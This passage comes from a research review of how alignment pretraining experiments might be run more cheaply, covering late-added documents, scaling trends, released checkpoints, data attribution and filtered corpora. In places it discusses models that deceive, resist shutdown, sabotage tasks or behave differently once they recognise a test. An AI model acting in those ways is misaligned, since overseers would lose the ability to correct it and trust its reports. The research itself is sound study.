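| Study | Model | New text added late | Training that followed | Effect of the late text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 500M tokens | General fine-tuning and preference training | Nearly as good as early text on similar questions |
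| Minder and colleagues | 3B | 2.7B tokens | Fine-tuning written to match the reflections | Helped with jailbreaks but not with values |
| Li and colleagues | 32B | 41M tokens | Fine-tuning on the same spec | Large drop in harmful actions by agents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Haiku-class | Not stated | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Improvement lasted |
| OpenAI | o4-mini size | 340M tokens | Reinforcement learning without safety training | Good and bad text differed only near the documents |
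| Baines and colleagues | 110B | 190M tokens | Fine-tuning with 2% opposing examples | Mostly overridden |

The amount of text does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues got a large effect with 41 million tokens, while OpenAI used eight times as many tokens and got almost no effect outside the two-option questions. Baines and colleagues varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and larger doses made the intended motive only slightly stronger. A much larger dose might still have helped OpenAI's model, but nothing in these results makes that likely.

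Model size may matter more. Baines and colleagues found that documents had no effect on a 4B model at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but a consistent effect on models with at least 12 billion parameters. The late reflections in the study by Minder and colleagues may have failed to change values because a 3B model is too small to learn a principle from them that quickly. If so, early insertion would look necessary at 3 billion parameters but less so in larger models. In the Minder study, the advantage of starting early was instead greater in the larger of the two models, but two sizes are too few to predict what happens at 30 billion parameters.

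The studies also used different kinds of text: Li and colleagues, like Anthropic, used documents that explain why a model should behave in a certain way, while OpenAI used stories about generic AIs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI. Baines and colleagues found that removing the worked examples of a rule from the documents made models less likely to follow the rule. Better documents might therefore have done more for OpenAI's model, as Tice expects.

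The training that follows seems to best explain when late documents work. They worked on agents when later training rewarded or demonstrated the same behaviour, as it did for Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues. They did little for agents when later training didn't target that behaviour, as in OpenAI's test, and failed when it favoured the opposite behaviour. Matching post-training wasn't enough to make the late reflections work in the 3B model, so it can't be the whole explanation.

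Timing is the hardest of these to judge, because only Minder and colleagues compared the same text early and late in equal amounts, and they did not use reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning but did not test adding the documents early. The missing experiment would train one model on the documents from the first token and another on the same documents late, then put both through the same heavy reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues have released their 3B models, so a team could try this on them without any pretraining, though models of that size can't act as agents.

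At 6.9 billion parameters, pretraining a control and an early arm with two seeds each would cost about $219,000. The late arms would start from the finished controls and add about $100 each. Almost all the cost of testing whether adding the data late can replace retraining would therefore come from the pretraining runs.

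## Smaller models, released checkpoints and data attribution as substitutes

Besides adding data late, researchers who cannot afford a full pretraining run can train many small models and extrapolate the trend to larger ones, study models that other teams have already trained, or estimate mathematically how a model would have turned out without certain documents. Each method can cost much less than the $54,800 for a single 7B run. All three work better for narrow properties, such as loss or knowledge of a fact, than for the behaviour of a capable assistant.

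### Many small models and a fitted trend

To estimate a property of a large model without training it, a team can measure that property in smaller models of several sizes, trained on several amounts of text, then fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. The Chinchilla scaling law came from work of this kind.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied how much a model gains from continued pretraining when its first stage was long. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text, then on code or mathematics, and varied the amount of each. Their more than 450 runs also covered related methods, such as enlarging a model partway through training. For continued pretraining, the loss followed

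loss = *A* · *D*₁^(−α₁) · *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log *D*₁) + *B* · *N*^(−β) + *E*

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the tokens in the first and second stages, *N* is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The α₃ term makes the loss fall more slowly with *D*₂ when *D*₁ is large, so a model that has already read a great deal learns less from each new token. If the same holds for documents about AI behaviour, late insertion will need more text in models with longer pretraining. That is only a guess, since the study measured loss and not behaviour.

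The project was cheap because one long run, saved at intervals, can replace many shorter ones. Liew and Kato estimate that it took 3,000 GPU-hours and cost around $10,000. However, 3,000 hours would cost only $6,000 at the $2 per hour they assume, and $8,200 at the October 2026 price of $2.74. By any of these estimates, the study cost less than a fifth of one 6.9B run.

Smaller models make the method cheaper still. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mix of training data, used models of 30 to 100 million parameters as proxies for larger ones. Training a 100-million-parameter proxy on 3.2 billion tokens took 1.7 GPU-hours, or less than $5. Training 1,024 of them took about as many GPU-hours as training one 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens. But testing the results at 1 and 4 billion parameters took about 25,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as all the proxies combined.

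### Where the trend misleads

Projection can fail even for loss, the easiest thing to project. Liew and Kato also doubled the size of some models by copying their layers and then continued training. Their formula predicted that, with enough further training, models with a short first stage would overtake those with a long one. To test this, they trained a tiny model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The differences were too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, so they couldn't tell whether the prediction was right.

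Behaviour is harder to extrapolate from small models, because a trend can only be fitted to an effect that those models already show. The benefit of token filtering grew steadily across the model sizes that Rathi and Radford trained, so a trend could be fitted to it. But the charter documents that Baines and colleagues used had no effect in a 4B model, so a team that stopped at that size would have predicted no effect in larger models and dropped the idea.

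The test itself can also hide an effect. Suppose a small model understands a tenth of the questions on a two-option test and guesses the rest. Then

measured gap ≈ share of questions understood × gap on those questions

If changing the data moves a model's answers by 30 points on the questions it understands, a small model that understands a tenth of the questions will show a gap of 3 points, which could be chance when each arm has one seed. A larger model that understands half of them will show a gap of 15 points, even though the data had the same influence. A line through those two results mostly tracks reading comprehension. This could partly explain why Minder and colleagues saw the benefit of early reflections grow with scale.

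Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training tokens, and list as an open question whether a fixed quantity would be enough for larger models. If the share has to stay at 1%, a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 150 billion synthetic tokens, which would cost about 27 times as much as the original 5.5 billion.

Some behaviours don't appear in small models, so there is nothing to fit. Sabotaging a long task requires planning, tool use and a sense of what supervisors can see. 7B models of this kind lack these abilities, so no arm would show sabotage, whatever its pretraining data. Two-option questions avoid this problem only if the answers predict what an agent would do, and in OpenAI's experiment they mostly did not.

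### Watching a behaviour appear in released checkpoints

Researchers can run the same test on a model's saved checkpoints to see when a behaviour appears, without doing any pretraining themselves.

Two open model families with released checkpoints are especially useful here. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, has models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. All of them were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can work out exactly which data had been used at any point. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints and data mixes are also public. Its models are much more capable than Pythia's and come with full post-training, so researchers can follow a trait from the early weeks of pretraining into the finished assistant.

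Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this with 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, described either as someone with the trait or as its opposite. Another model discarded the continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The team then recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote the remaining texts and subtracted one average from the other:

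persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

They tested the vector by adding it to the model's activations while the model answered neutral questions, then checking whether the trait became stronger in its answers.

The method worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished, post-trained assistant. The results broadly held for Apertus-8B, although evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The method needed little compute because it used only a few hundred short texts per trait and checkpoint.

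This is good evidence that post-training does not create these traits from nothing. It doesn't show which pretraining text produces them, a question Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave to future work. Developers shuffle pretraining text, so a model that has read 12 billion tokens has read a little of everything, from villains' speeches to computer code. The date on which a trait appears therefore can't show which kind of text produced it. Humour probably came late because jokes require more skill with language. The dates are also upper limits, since the method only works once a model can write coherently.

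The timing of a change in behaviour looks more informative when the data changes at the same point, for example at the start of midtraining, although the learning rate and the length of the texts usually change then too.

To show the causal effect of training data, a team has to fork a checkpoint and train the copies on different data. Olmo 3's public data makes this possible, but the copies keep what the model learned from text before the fork.

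### Borrowing a finished experiment

A matched suite is a set of models that differ only in a deliberate change to their training. Once one team has paid for the pretraining ablation, others can run further tests on the models. Tice and colleagues released their 6.9B models with the filtered corpora, synthetic documents and test questions, so nobody else has to spend $219,200 on the four main arms.

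The suite is particularly useful for studying what happens after pretraining. For about $1,600, another team could fine-tune all four models on the situations in the test, which the original post-training did not cover. Researchers can also compare two models' internal activity to find out what the added documents changed.

Researchers who reuse a released model suite can only study the changes its makers chose. This suite has no model for testing the effect of science fiction separately from other discussion of AI, because the filter removed both. The models are also weak, and each condition was trained with only one seed. Reusing the suite is still the most efficient option in alignment pretraining research at the moment, and similar suites at 30 billion parameters would be far more useful to the field than another at 7 billion.

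### Estimating the effect of removing one document

Data attribution tries to identify the training documents behind a particular output. The ideal method is to delete a document, pretrain the model again and see what changes, which nobody can afford to do for billions of documents. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

change in loss on *q* if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

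Here *z* is a training document, *q* is the output under study and *n* is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(*z*) gives, for each parameter, the change in the loss on *z* when that parameter moves slightly. The Hessian, *H*, describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their final values.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of *z* measures how strongly the document pulls on each parameter. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ converts that pull into the distance the parameter moves, which is smaller where the loss curves sharply and the other documents hold the parameter in place. The gradient of *q* then gives the effect of that movement on the output.

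In a model with one parameter and 100 training documents, suppose *z* has a gradient of 2 and the curvature is 4. Removing *z* moves the parameter by 2 ÷ (4 × 100) = 0.005. If the loss on *q* rises by 3 per unit of movement, removing *z* raises that loss by 0.015, so *z* had made the model more likely to produce *q*.

A 7B model's Hessian would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with small matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from them. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach.

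More recent attribution methods account for the training process as well as the final model. SOURCE divides training into a few segments. MAGIC works backwards through every step and estimates the influence of training data almost exactly, but it has to run the training itself and save intermediate states. For pretraining, it would therefore use more compute than the run it was meant to replace.

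### How well the estimates match retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four attribution methods with actual retraining in their paper on *Bergson*, an open library of attribution tools. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, 400 times, leaving out different examples each time. They then scored each method on how well it predicted the order of the results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

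| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods that scale to large models are therefore the least accurate, and that result comes from fine-tuning, which involves much less data than pretraining. *STRIDE* (2026) ran a similar test on pretrained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, each with 256 subsets of the pretraining data. RDS, an earlier method, had a correlation of only about 0.07 at every model size and took 24 hours. STRIDE outperformed all the earlier methods in the comparison and took 9.9 hours on the largest model.

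A method with low correlations may still pick out the right kind of text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2-type models pretrained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence that had a certain grammatical feature or supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the remaining text. For questions that only the original model got right, they checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

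For one grammatical feature, up to 86% of the sentences that data attribution selected were directly relevant. The best result was 51% for two other features, 30% for reflexive words such as "himself", and 35% or less for facts. Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Keyword search found the sentences with reflexive words perfectly, though it did worse on facts. The project took 1,730 GPU-hours in total. To save compute, the team scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

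At larger scale, data attribution is affordable, but checking it by retraining is not. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used 384 A100-hours, or about $690 at $1.79 per A100-hour, to trace the training origins of particular internal components in a 7B model. Its main retraining checks stopped at models of 160 million parameters because of the cost. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters for its validation, and the same check on larger models was beyond its budget. No published check of this kind covers the removal of a theme from a 7B pretraining run.

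### Why a theme is harder than a document

Alignment researchers usually want to know how a model would change if a whole category of text, such as stories about treacherous machines, were left out of its training data. The standard approach is to add up the attribution scores of the individual documents. This assumes that each document contributes independently, but many of these stories make the same point. If 50 documents teach a model the same thing, removing any one changes almost nothing, so the sum of their scores is close to zero even though removing all 50 may change the model a great deal.

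Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing part of the calculation. If *uᵢ* is the movement of the parameters associated with document *i* and *u* is the total for the group, their estimate is

(1/*n*) × ∇L(*q*)ᵀ*u* + (1/2*n*²) × *u*ᵀ*H*_q *u*

where *H*_q is the curvature of the loss on *q*. The first term is the usual sum. The second covers every pair of documents in the group, so when the documents push the model in the same direction it grows with the square of their number.

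If the first term is 0.0001 for one document and the second is 0.000001, leaving out the second causes an error of about 1%. For 1,000 similar documents, the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 from the sum of scores and 1.1 from the fuller estimate. The correction matched retraining much better than the plain sum did on small models, the largest an image classifier, but Heo and colleagues did not test it by removing text from a pretraining corpus. Their formula still assumes fairly small changes to the model, and removing a theme as common as AI is not a small change.

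Repetition also makes individual documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. The share found by another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%.

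Part of the cause is that the usual loss has almost no gradient on words the model already predicts confidently, which can include the words that state the fact. Several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents when they used a different loss and only the highest-scoring words in each document. These changes are likely to help with pretraining data too, though tracing a fact that appears in a few dozen documents is still very different from tracing a theme that runs through millions.

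*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues scored the training documents of a 160-million-parameter model for their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

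The team had more success by scoring single words instead of documents and penalising the worst 2% during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The words chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on the same corpus. Toxicity suits this method because a few words can carry it, whereas a story about an AI that deceives its makers may contain no objectionable words.

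### Tracing misaligned behaviour

Attribution has had some success with misalignment that comes from fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to choose examples of bad advice. Training on high-scoring examples led to more misalignment than training on low-scoring ones, but the reason is unclear. The wrongness and assertiveness of the advice correlated somewhat with the scores, but choosing examples by those qualities didn't work as well.

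Tracing misalignment back to pretraining is less conclusive. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) started with internal features that make a model behave badly when researchers amplify them, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were stories about villains and domination. The documents came from an open corpus because the models' own training data is not public.

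Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did. The villain stories are evidently related to the features but may not be their source. The fine-tuning result doesn't rule them out, though, because pretraining on a story may have a different effect from fine-tuning on it afterwards.

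Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should suggest changes to the training data, which researchers then test by training on the changed data. This suits pretraining ablations well, because a $690 tracing run can help a team decide which text to remove in a $54,800 arm, although it can't replace that arm. The tracing run would be worth the money even if it only occasionally prevented a badly chosen arm.

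## Which alignment questions still need a full pretraining run

Whether a question needs a full run depends on how late in training the two models being compared can start to differ without changing the question. If they can start to differ after the base model is finished, a released base model is enough, and each arm costs a few hundred dollars at 7 billion parameters. If they can start to differ after 80% of pretraining, each new arm needs a saved checkpoint and a fifth of a run. If they have to differ from the first token, every arm needs a full run because no earlier training can be reused.

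### Where a finished model falls short

Studying how a model behaves if it never learned about a subject can require a full pretraining run without that material. Unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model give uninformative answers about chosen material, can leave the knowledge recoverable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without the material. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's score on the target material from 78.9 to 0, but brief retraining brought it back to 78.2. Compressing the model's weights to 4-bit numbers did not restore the score, so gentler checks like this one would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

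Retraining a model on the deleted documents is a weak test of whether it still holds the deleted knowledge, because the documents would also teach a model that had never seen them. Training on unrelated text is a better test, because a model that never learned the material has nothing to recover. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia text. This weakened the protection of those that had been through circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. The models pretrained on filtered data knew as little about the dangerous biology as before.

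The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the relevant weights unchanged and adds a small change that stops them from affecting the output. Almost any further training can disturb that change. An unlearned model that answers as though it had never heard of a treacherous AI may therefore still contain the concept, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a model without the concept would behave.

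Studying the effect of data order still requires a full pretraining run. A finished model has already been trained on its whole corpus, so it cannot show what would have happened if text about right conduct had come before text about fraud and cruelty. The best evidence that order matters comes from Minder and colleagues, who found a gap of up to 19 points between adding the same reflections early and adding them late.

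**Scale.** Some effects barely appear in small models. On the same test of risky choices, the early reflections beat ordinary pretraining by about 2 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 18 at 3 billion. Scale requires a new pretraining run only in combination with another condition, because a team can otherwise download a large base model and train it further on new text. For example, studying a 70-billion-parameter model that has never read about AI requires training one from scratch.

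Testing whether a trait arose by chance in pretraining requires separate pretraining runs, because copies that branch from one checkpoint share its random starting point. The 25 BERT models that differed in gender bias despite nearly identical training came from separate runs.

Korbak and colleagues marked good and bad text from the start of pretraining to test whether a model would learn unwanted behavior in the first place. Applying the same marking to a finished model tests whether it can unlearn that behavior, so the original question still needs a pretraining run.

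### Would a model deceive people if it had never read about misbehaving AI?

Tice and colleagues made the only direct attempt. Their filtered model chose misaligned options somewhat less often than the ordinary one, but little of the gap remained after post-training. O'Brien, a co-author, calls the improvement modest and says it is unclear whether the effect gets stronger or weaker in larger models.

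A model could learn to deceive or to resist shutdown from at least three sources: stories about AI, stories about people, and training on tasks. Characters lie and try to stay alive in many novels, and a filter on AI text leaves those novels in. In task training, an agent with the goal of finishing a job can infer that being switched off would prevent it. If a model pretrained without AI text still resisted shutdown, stories about AI couldn't be the only source, but separating the other two would require testing the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

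The filter creates its own confound. OpenAI warned that adding documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. Conversely, a model that has never read about AI evaluations is less likely to suspect that it is in one, so it might misbehave more openly than the control even if both have the same underlying tendencies. A filter on everything about AI also removes transcripts of assistants behaving well, which are common in recent web text.

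The control corpus also changes over time. O'Brien points out that future models will be trained on detailed post-mortems of a real AI incident unless developers filter them out. A comparison on an older corpus may understate the effect of this newer text.

#### Models that stop at a date

Another way to keep AI out of the data is to use only old text. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web text with the same architecture and compute. By the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, each model takes about 20,000 GPU-hours and costs $56,000 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, so the pair would cost about as much as two of the 6.9B alignment models.

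An open question is how much of what researchers believe about language models is true only because nearly every model has trained, directly or indirectly, on the web. This question applies to models' dispositions too, and comparing talkie with its twin could help answer it, though the comparison has several weaknesses as a test of the AI-stories hypothesis.

- **Leakage.** The team wrote a classifier to catch anachronisms, but the 13B model still knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books come with modern introductions, and some documents carry the wrong date.
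- **Post-training.** The team built its first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to avoid modern ideas of a chat assistant. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. An earlier 7B version came out of this kind of training speaking in listicles. If the style of a modern assistant can get in this way, so can its attitudes.
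- **Capability.** Given examples, talkie can write one-line Python programs or make small edits to the ones it has seen. That is far from sabotaging a software project.
- **Text quality.** Scanned books are full of transcription errors. In the team's tests, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning.

A 1930 cutoff doesn't remove stories about rebellious machines from the training data, either. The robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and reached English-speaking audiences in the early 1920s, and *Frankenstein* is a century older than the play.

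Pretraining a small model has become cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model with a data cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80 in total. That model is much too small for studying deception. Levine and colleagues think they can gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT, which would be much better suited to such research.

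### Would a model speak of its own experience without text about consciousness?

Language models sometimes generate claims that they have feelings or inner experience. These claims are hard to interpret because the models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing on the subject. Chalmers (2023) raises this problem in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, where he discusses LaMDA, a Google chatbot that, when questioned, generated the claim that it was aware of its existence. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner had proposed a test in which a compelling description of consciousness is some evidence that a system is conscious, provided the system wasn't trained on the subject. Chalmers asks whether anyone can build a language model that meets this condition.

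The LessWrong post *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness* proposes removing text about consciousness and similar ideas from a corpus, then training a model of about a trillion parameters on the rest. The model would copy the design of Kimi K2, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The post estimates that the compute would cost $3 million to $30 million, which is plausible, since DeepSeek-V3, a similar design, would cost $7.6 million at the October price. But the estimate seems to cover only one model. Kimi K2 itself can't serve as the control unless the experimenters have its training data, so a proper comparison would cost at least twice as much.

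They expect filtering to cost about $30,000 for a first dataset and $1 million for the full one. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* covered 550 billion tokens and used 80 H100s for a day and a half, which costs $7,900. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $215,000. Consciousness is harder to filter for than virology and would need a more expensive filter, so $1 million isn't excessive.

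#### How large the model has to be

The plan for a trillion-parameter model rests on a claim from Anima Labs, a group that studies the behaviour of language models, that interesting introspective abilities need at least 70 billion parameters. A commenter thinks this figure came from one member of the group. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) cites research that found introspective abilities in models with 7 billion parameters, and another commenter expects interesting results at around 30 billion.

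*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted several companies' models to attend to their own processing, with 50 trials per model in each condition, and found that larger and newer models generally reported experience more often. A small model pretrained on filtered data might therefore report none because it is too small, not because of the filtering. But newer models' training data also contains more text about chatbots that claim to be conscious, so size may not explain the trend.

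According to comments on the post, one researcher has already trained filtered models of about 3 billion parameters and plans to reach 8 billion. Most of the recent work went into the filter. The researcher worries that after a positive result, someone will search the released data and find documents about consciousness that the filter missed.

#### What the result would mean

The harder problem is deciding what to remove. Fiction often describes people wondering, wanting and remembering. A strict filter would remove so much of it that the model might not understand the questions, while a loose one would leave enough for the model to reconstruct the idea of consciousness. One commenter suggests training a separate model with an unrelated concept, such as love, filtered out of its data. If that model reinvents love as readily as the other reinvents consciousness, the result is about how models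 fill gaps in their data. A footnote in the post describes a similar control, which I think should be part of the main design.

The filtered model also wouldn't know the word "conscious", so researchers couldn't ask it directly whether it is conscious. One proposal is to use questions without technical vocabulary to look for the odd intuitions people have about their own minds, such as the thought that another person's red might look like one's own green.

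A positive result would be interesting if the filter held up, but a negative one would settle little, because a model with no inner experience and one that has it but lacks the words for it would both say nothing about it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests a test that needs less compute, using WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, on the grounds that its data is factual. But WikiBERT doesn't meet Schneider and Turner's condition, because Wikipedia has long articles on consciousness and qualia, and a BERT model fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation.

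### Do values taught early survive long reinforcement learning?

The decisive experiment would put a control, an early arm and a late arm through the same heavy reinforcement learning, but nobody has published it. Minder and colleagues list the question as open and note that reinforcement learning can erode alignment.

The team does have evidence that values learned in pretraining reach the assistant and are not just an effect of post-training. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of their constitution, then gave the models prompts to which the article applied. The ordinary model never cited the article because it had never seen it. The model with early reflections cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training, so some of what it learned in pretraining carried over. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% improved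 resistance to jailbreaks but changed the results on values very little.

A first experiment with the team's released 3B models would cost about $52,000 if the ordinary, early and late versions each got as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as a pretraining run takes. But reinforcement learning on models of that size would be limited to simple tasks.

### Is a bad disposition a chance result of one run?

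A developer that finds a worrying trait in a new model can test whether its recipe reliably produces the trait by first repeating post-training from the same base model with different seeds, which costs about $400 per run for a 7B model. If the trait appears in only some runs, random variation in post-training is enough to explain it. If it appears in every run, the cause is either the recipe or something peculiar to that base model, and distinguishing the two requires another pretraining run.

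Two more runs are quite informative if both show the trait. If chance produces it in one run in five, both would show it only 4% of the time, so seeing it twice more points strongly to the recipe. Ruling a trait out takes far more runs. To be 95% confident that a recipe produces it in fewer than one run in ten, a team needs 29 runs without it, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Those runs would cost $1.6 million at 6.9 billion parameters, and nobody will do them at the frontier.

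### Questions that need no new run

A team can find out whether a base model already shows a behaviour by testing it. Finding out whether a particular fine-tuning set causes a behaviour is nearly as easy, since the team can fine-tune one copy of the model on that set and another on something harmless. *Consciousness Cluster* did this for a question related to the one above. Its team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to say that it is conscious, and the model also took on new preferences. This shows what follows when a model claims to be conscious, whether or not the claim is true.

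Researchers can also find the internal mechanism of a learned behaviour without pretraining. Vetter and colleagues compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened ones linked to safety and to being an assistant. Amplifying single features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. Where the features came from is still an open question, and answering it would need a pretraining run.

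The table gives the cheapest experiment I expect to be informative for each question, with its GPU cost at three sizes. The ranges use the low and high cases for one arm given earlier, plus 15% for failed pretraining runs, and exclude data preparation. The frontier figures for late training assume that the original run used 15 trillion tokens. The reinforcement learning row assumes that this stage costs as much as one arm, and that the late arms start from the controls' base models.

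| Question | Cheapest informative experiment | What it leaves unsettled | 7B | 70B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the base model already behave this way? | Run a two-option test on it | Which text taught it | Under $100 | Under $100 | Under $1,000 |
| Does this fine-tuning set cause it? | Fine-tune on 4B tokens | Whether pretraining made it easy to learn | $400 | $4,600 | $4,000 to $51,000 |
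| Does text about good AIs help? | Add 1B tokens late, then fine-tune | Whether earlier text would last longer | $500 | $5,800 | $5,000 to $63,000 |
| Would it deceive or resist shutdown without reading about bad AI? | Control and filtered arm, two seeds each | Whether human characters or task training taught it | $184,000 to $3.4M | $22M to $111M | $64M to $874M |
| Would it speak of experience without text on consciousness? | Control, filtered arm and an arm without another concept, one seed | Whether it has any experience | $138,000 to $2.5M | $16M to $83M | $48M to $656M |
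| Do early values survive long reinforcement learning? | Control, early and late arms, two seeds | Other tasks and rewards | $460,000 to $8.4M | $54M to $278M | $161M to $2.2B |
| Is the disposition a chance result? | Two more control runs | How rare it is, if it doesn't recur | $92,000 to $1.7M | $11M to $56M | $32M to $437M |
| Is a new objective from the first token better than later correction? | Control and altered arm, two seeds each | Other objectives | $184,000 to $3.4M | $22M to $111M | $64M to $874M |

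The real price of the question about deception starts somewhere between the 7B and 70B columns, because 7B models are too weak for it.

### Objections to paying for full runs

#### Reinforcement learning may swamp the effect

In OpenAI's experiment with added documents, further reinforcement learning affected results on most chat tests more than the choice of documents did. If this holds generally, a compute-intensive pretraining ablation would measure a difference that disappears before release.

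There are two replies to this. OpenAI tested only documents added late, and said that the effects of earlier ones might last. Tice and colleagues also cite research by Ji and others on "alignment elasticity", the tendency of a model to drift back towards what it learned in pretraining after further training changes it, and read it as evidence that this tendency grows with model size and data. That would make frontier models harder to change in post-training, although the research doesn't measure the effect of months of reinforcement learning.

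I think the objection is a good reason for a team to put the released 3B and 6.9B models through heavy reinforcement learning before it asks for $22 million. If the differences vanish in all of them, the case for a 70B experiment on the same documents is weak.

#### The result holds for one recipe

A frontier ablation would test only one architecture, one corpus, one optimiser and one style of post-training, so its results might not generalise. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, though they are somewhat reassured that their two model sizes agreed. Evidence so far supports the concern. The documents that worked well at 6.9 billion parameters did little for an OpenAI model with different training, and the benefit of the early reflections on moral dilemmas disappeared when the post-training data didn't match them.

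It makes sense for outsiders who want a general law to spend the money on testing several training recipes. Three different recipes at 7 billion parameters, each with a control, one altered arm and two seeds, would cost about $550,000 in the low case, a small fraction of the cost of one 70B experiment. Whether a result holds across recipes matters less to a laboratory, which mainly needs to know about its own. Even a laboratory's result soon goes out of date, though, because its recipe will have changed by the next model.

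#### Laboratories could use runs they already make

According to the consciousness proposal, the laboratories could easily run its experiment but may see it as a waste of resources or as unrelated to their business, or may worry about what they would find. The extra cost to a laboratory is lower than the table suggests because its production model can serve as the control, so a single-seed comparison needs one additional frontier run instead of two.

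A series of smaller models may make a full run unnecessary. Developers usually train such a series before a large run and extrapolate from it. If each model takes a tenth of the compute of the next one up, the smaller models together take about 11% of the compute of the large run. Repeating the series with altered data would cost about $21 million for a large run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or $1.6 million for one of 10²⁵, and developers have already paid for the series with unaltered data. For the 10²⁶ run, the biggest of the smaller models would take 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than any published alignment ablation.

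This also answers OpenAI's worry that changes to pretraining are riskier to try, because developers use a series of small models to find out whether a change is safe to make.

The version that takes the least compute needs no new training. Laboratories constantly compare data mixtures, and some of those mixtures must differ in how much text about AI they contain. Running alignment tests on the resulting base models would take almost no compute. But developers choose the mixtures to improve capabilities, so they will also differ in many other ways. Most of these models also never go through full post-training. Adding supervised fine-tuning to each one would take a manageable amount of compute, but adding reinforcement learning could take a great deal.

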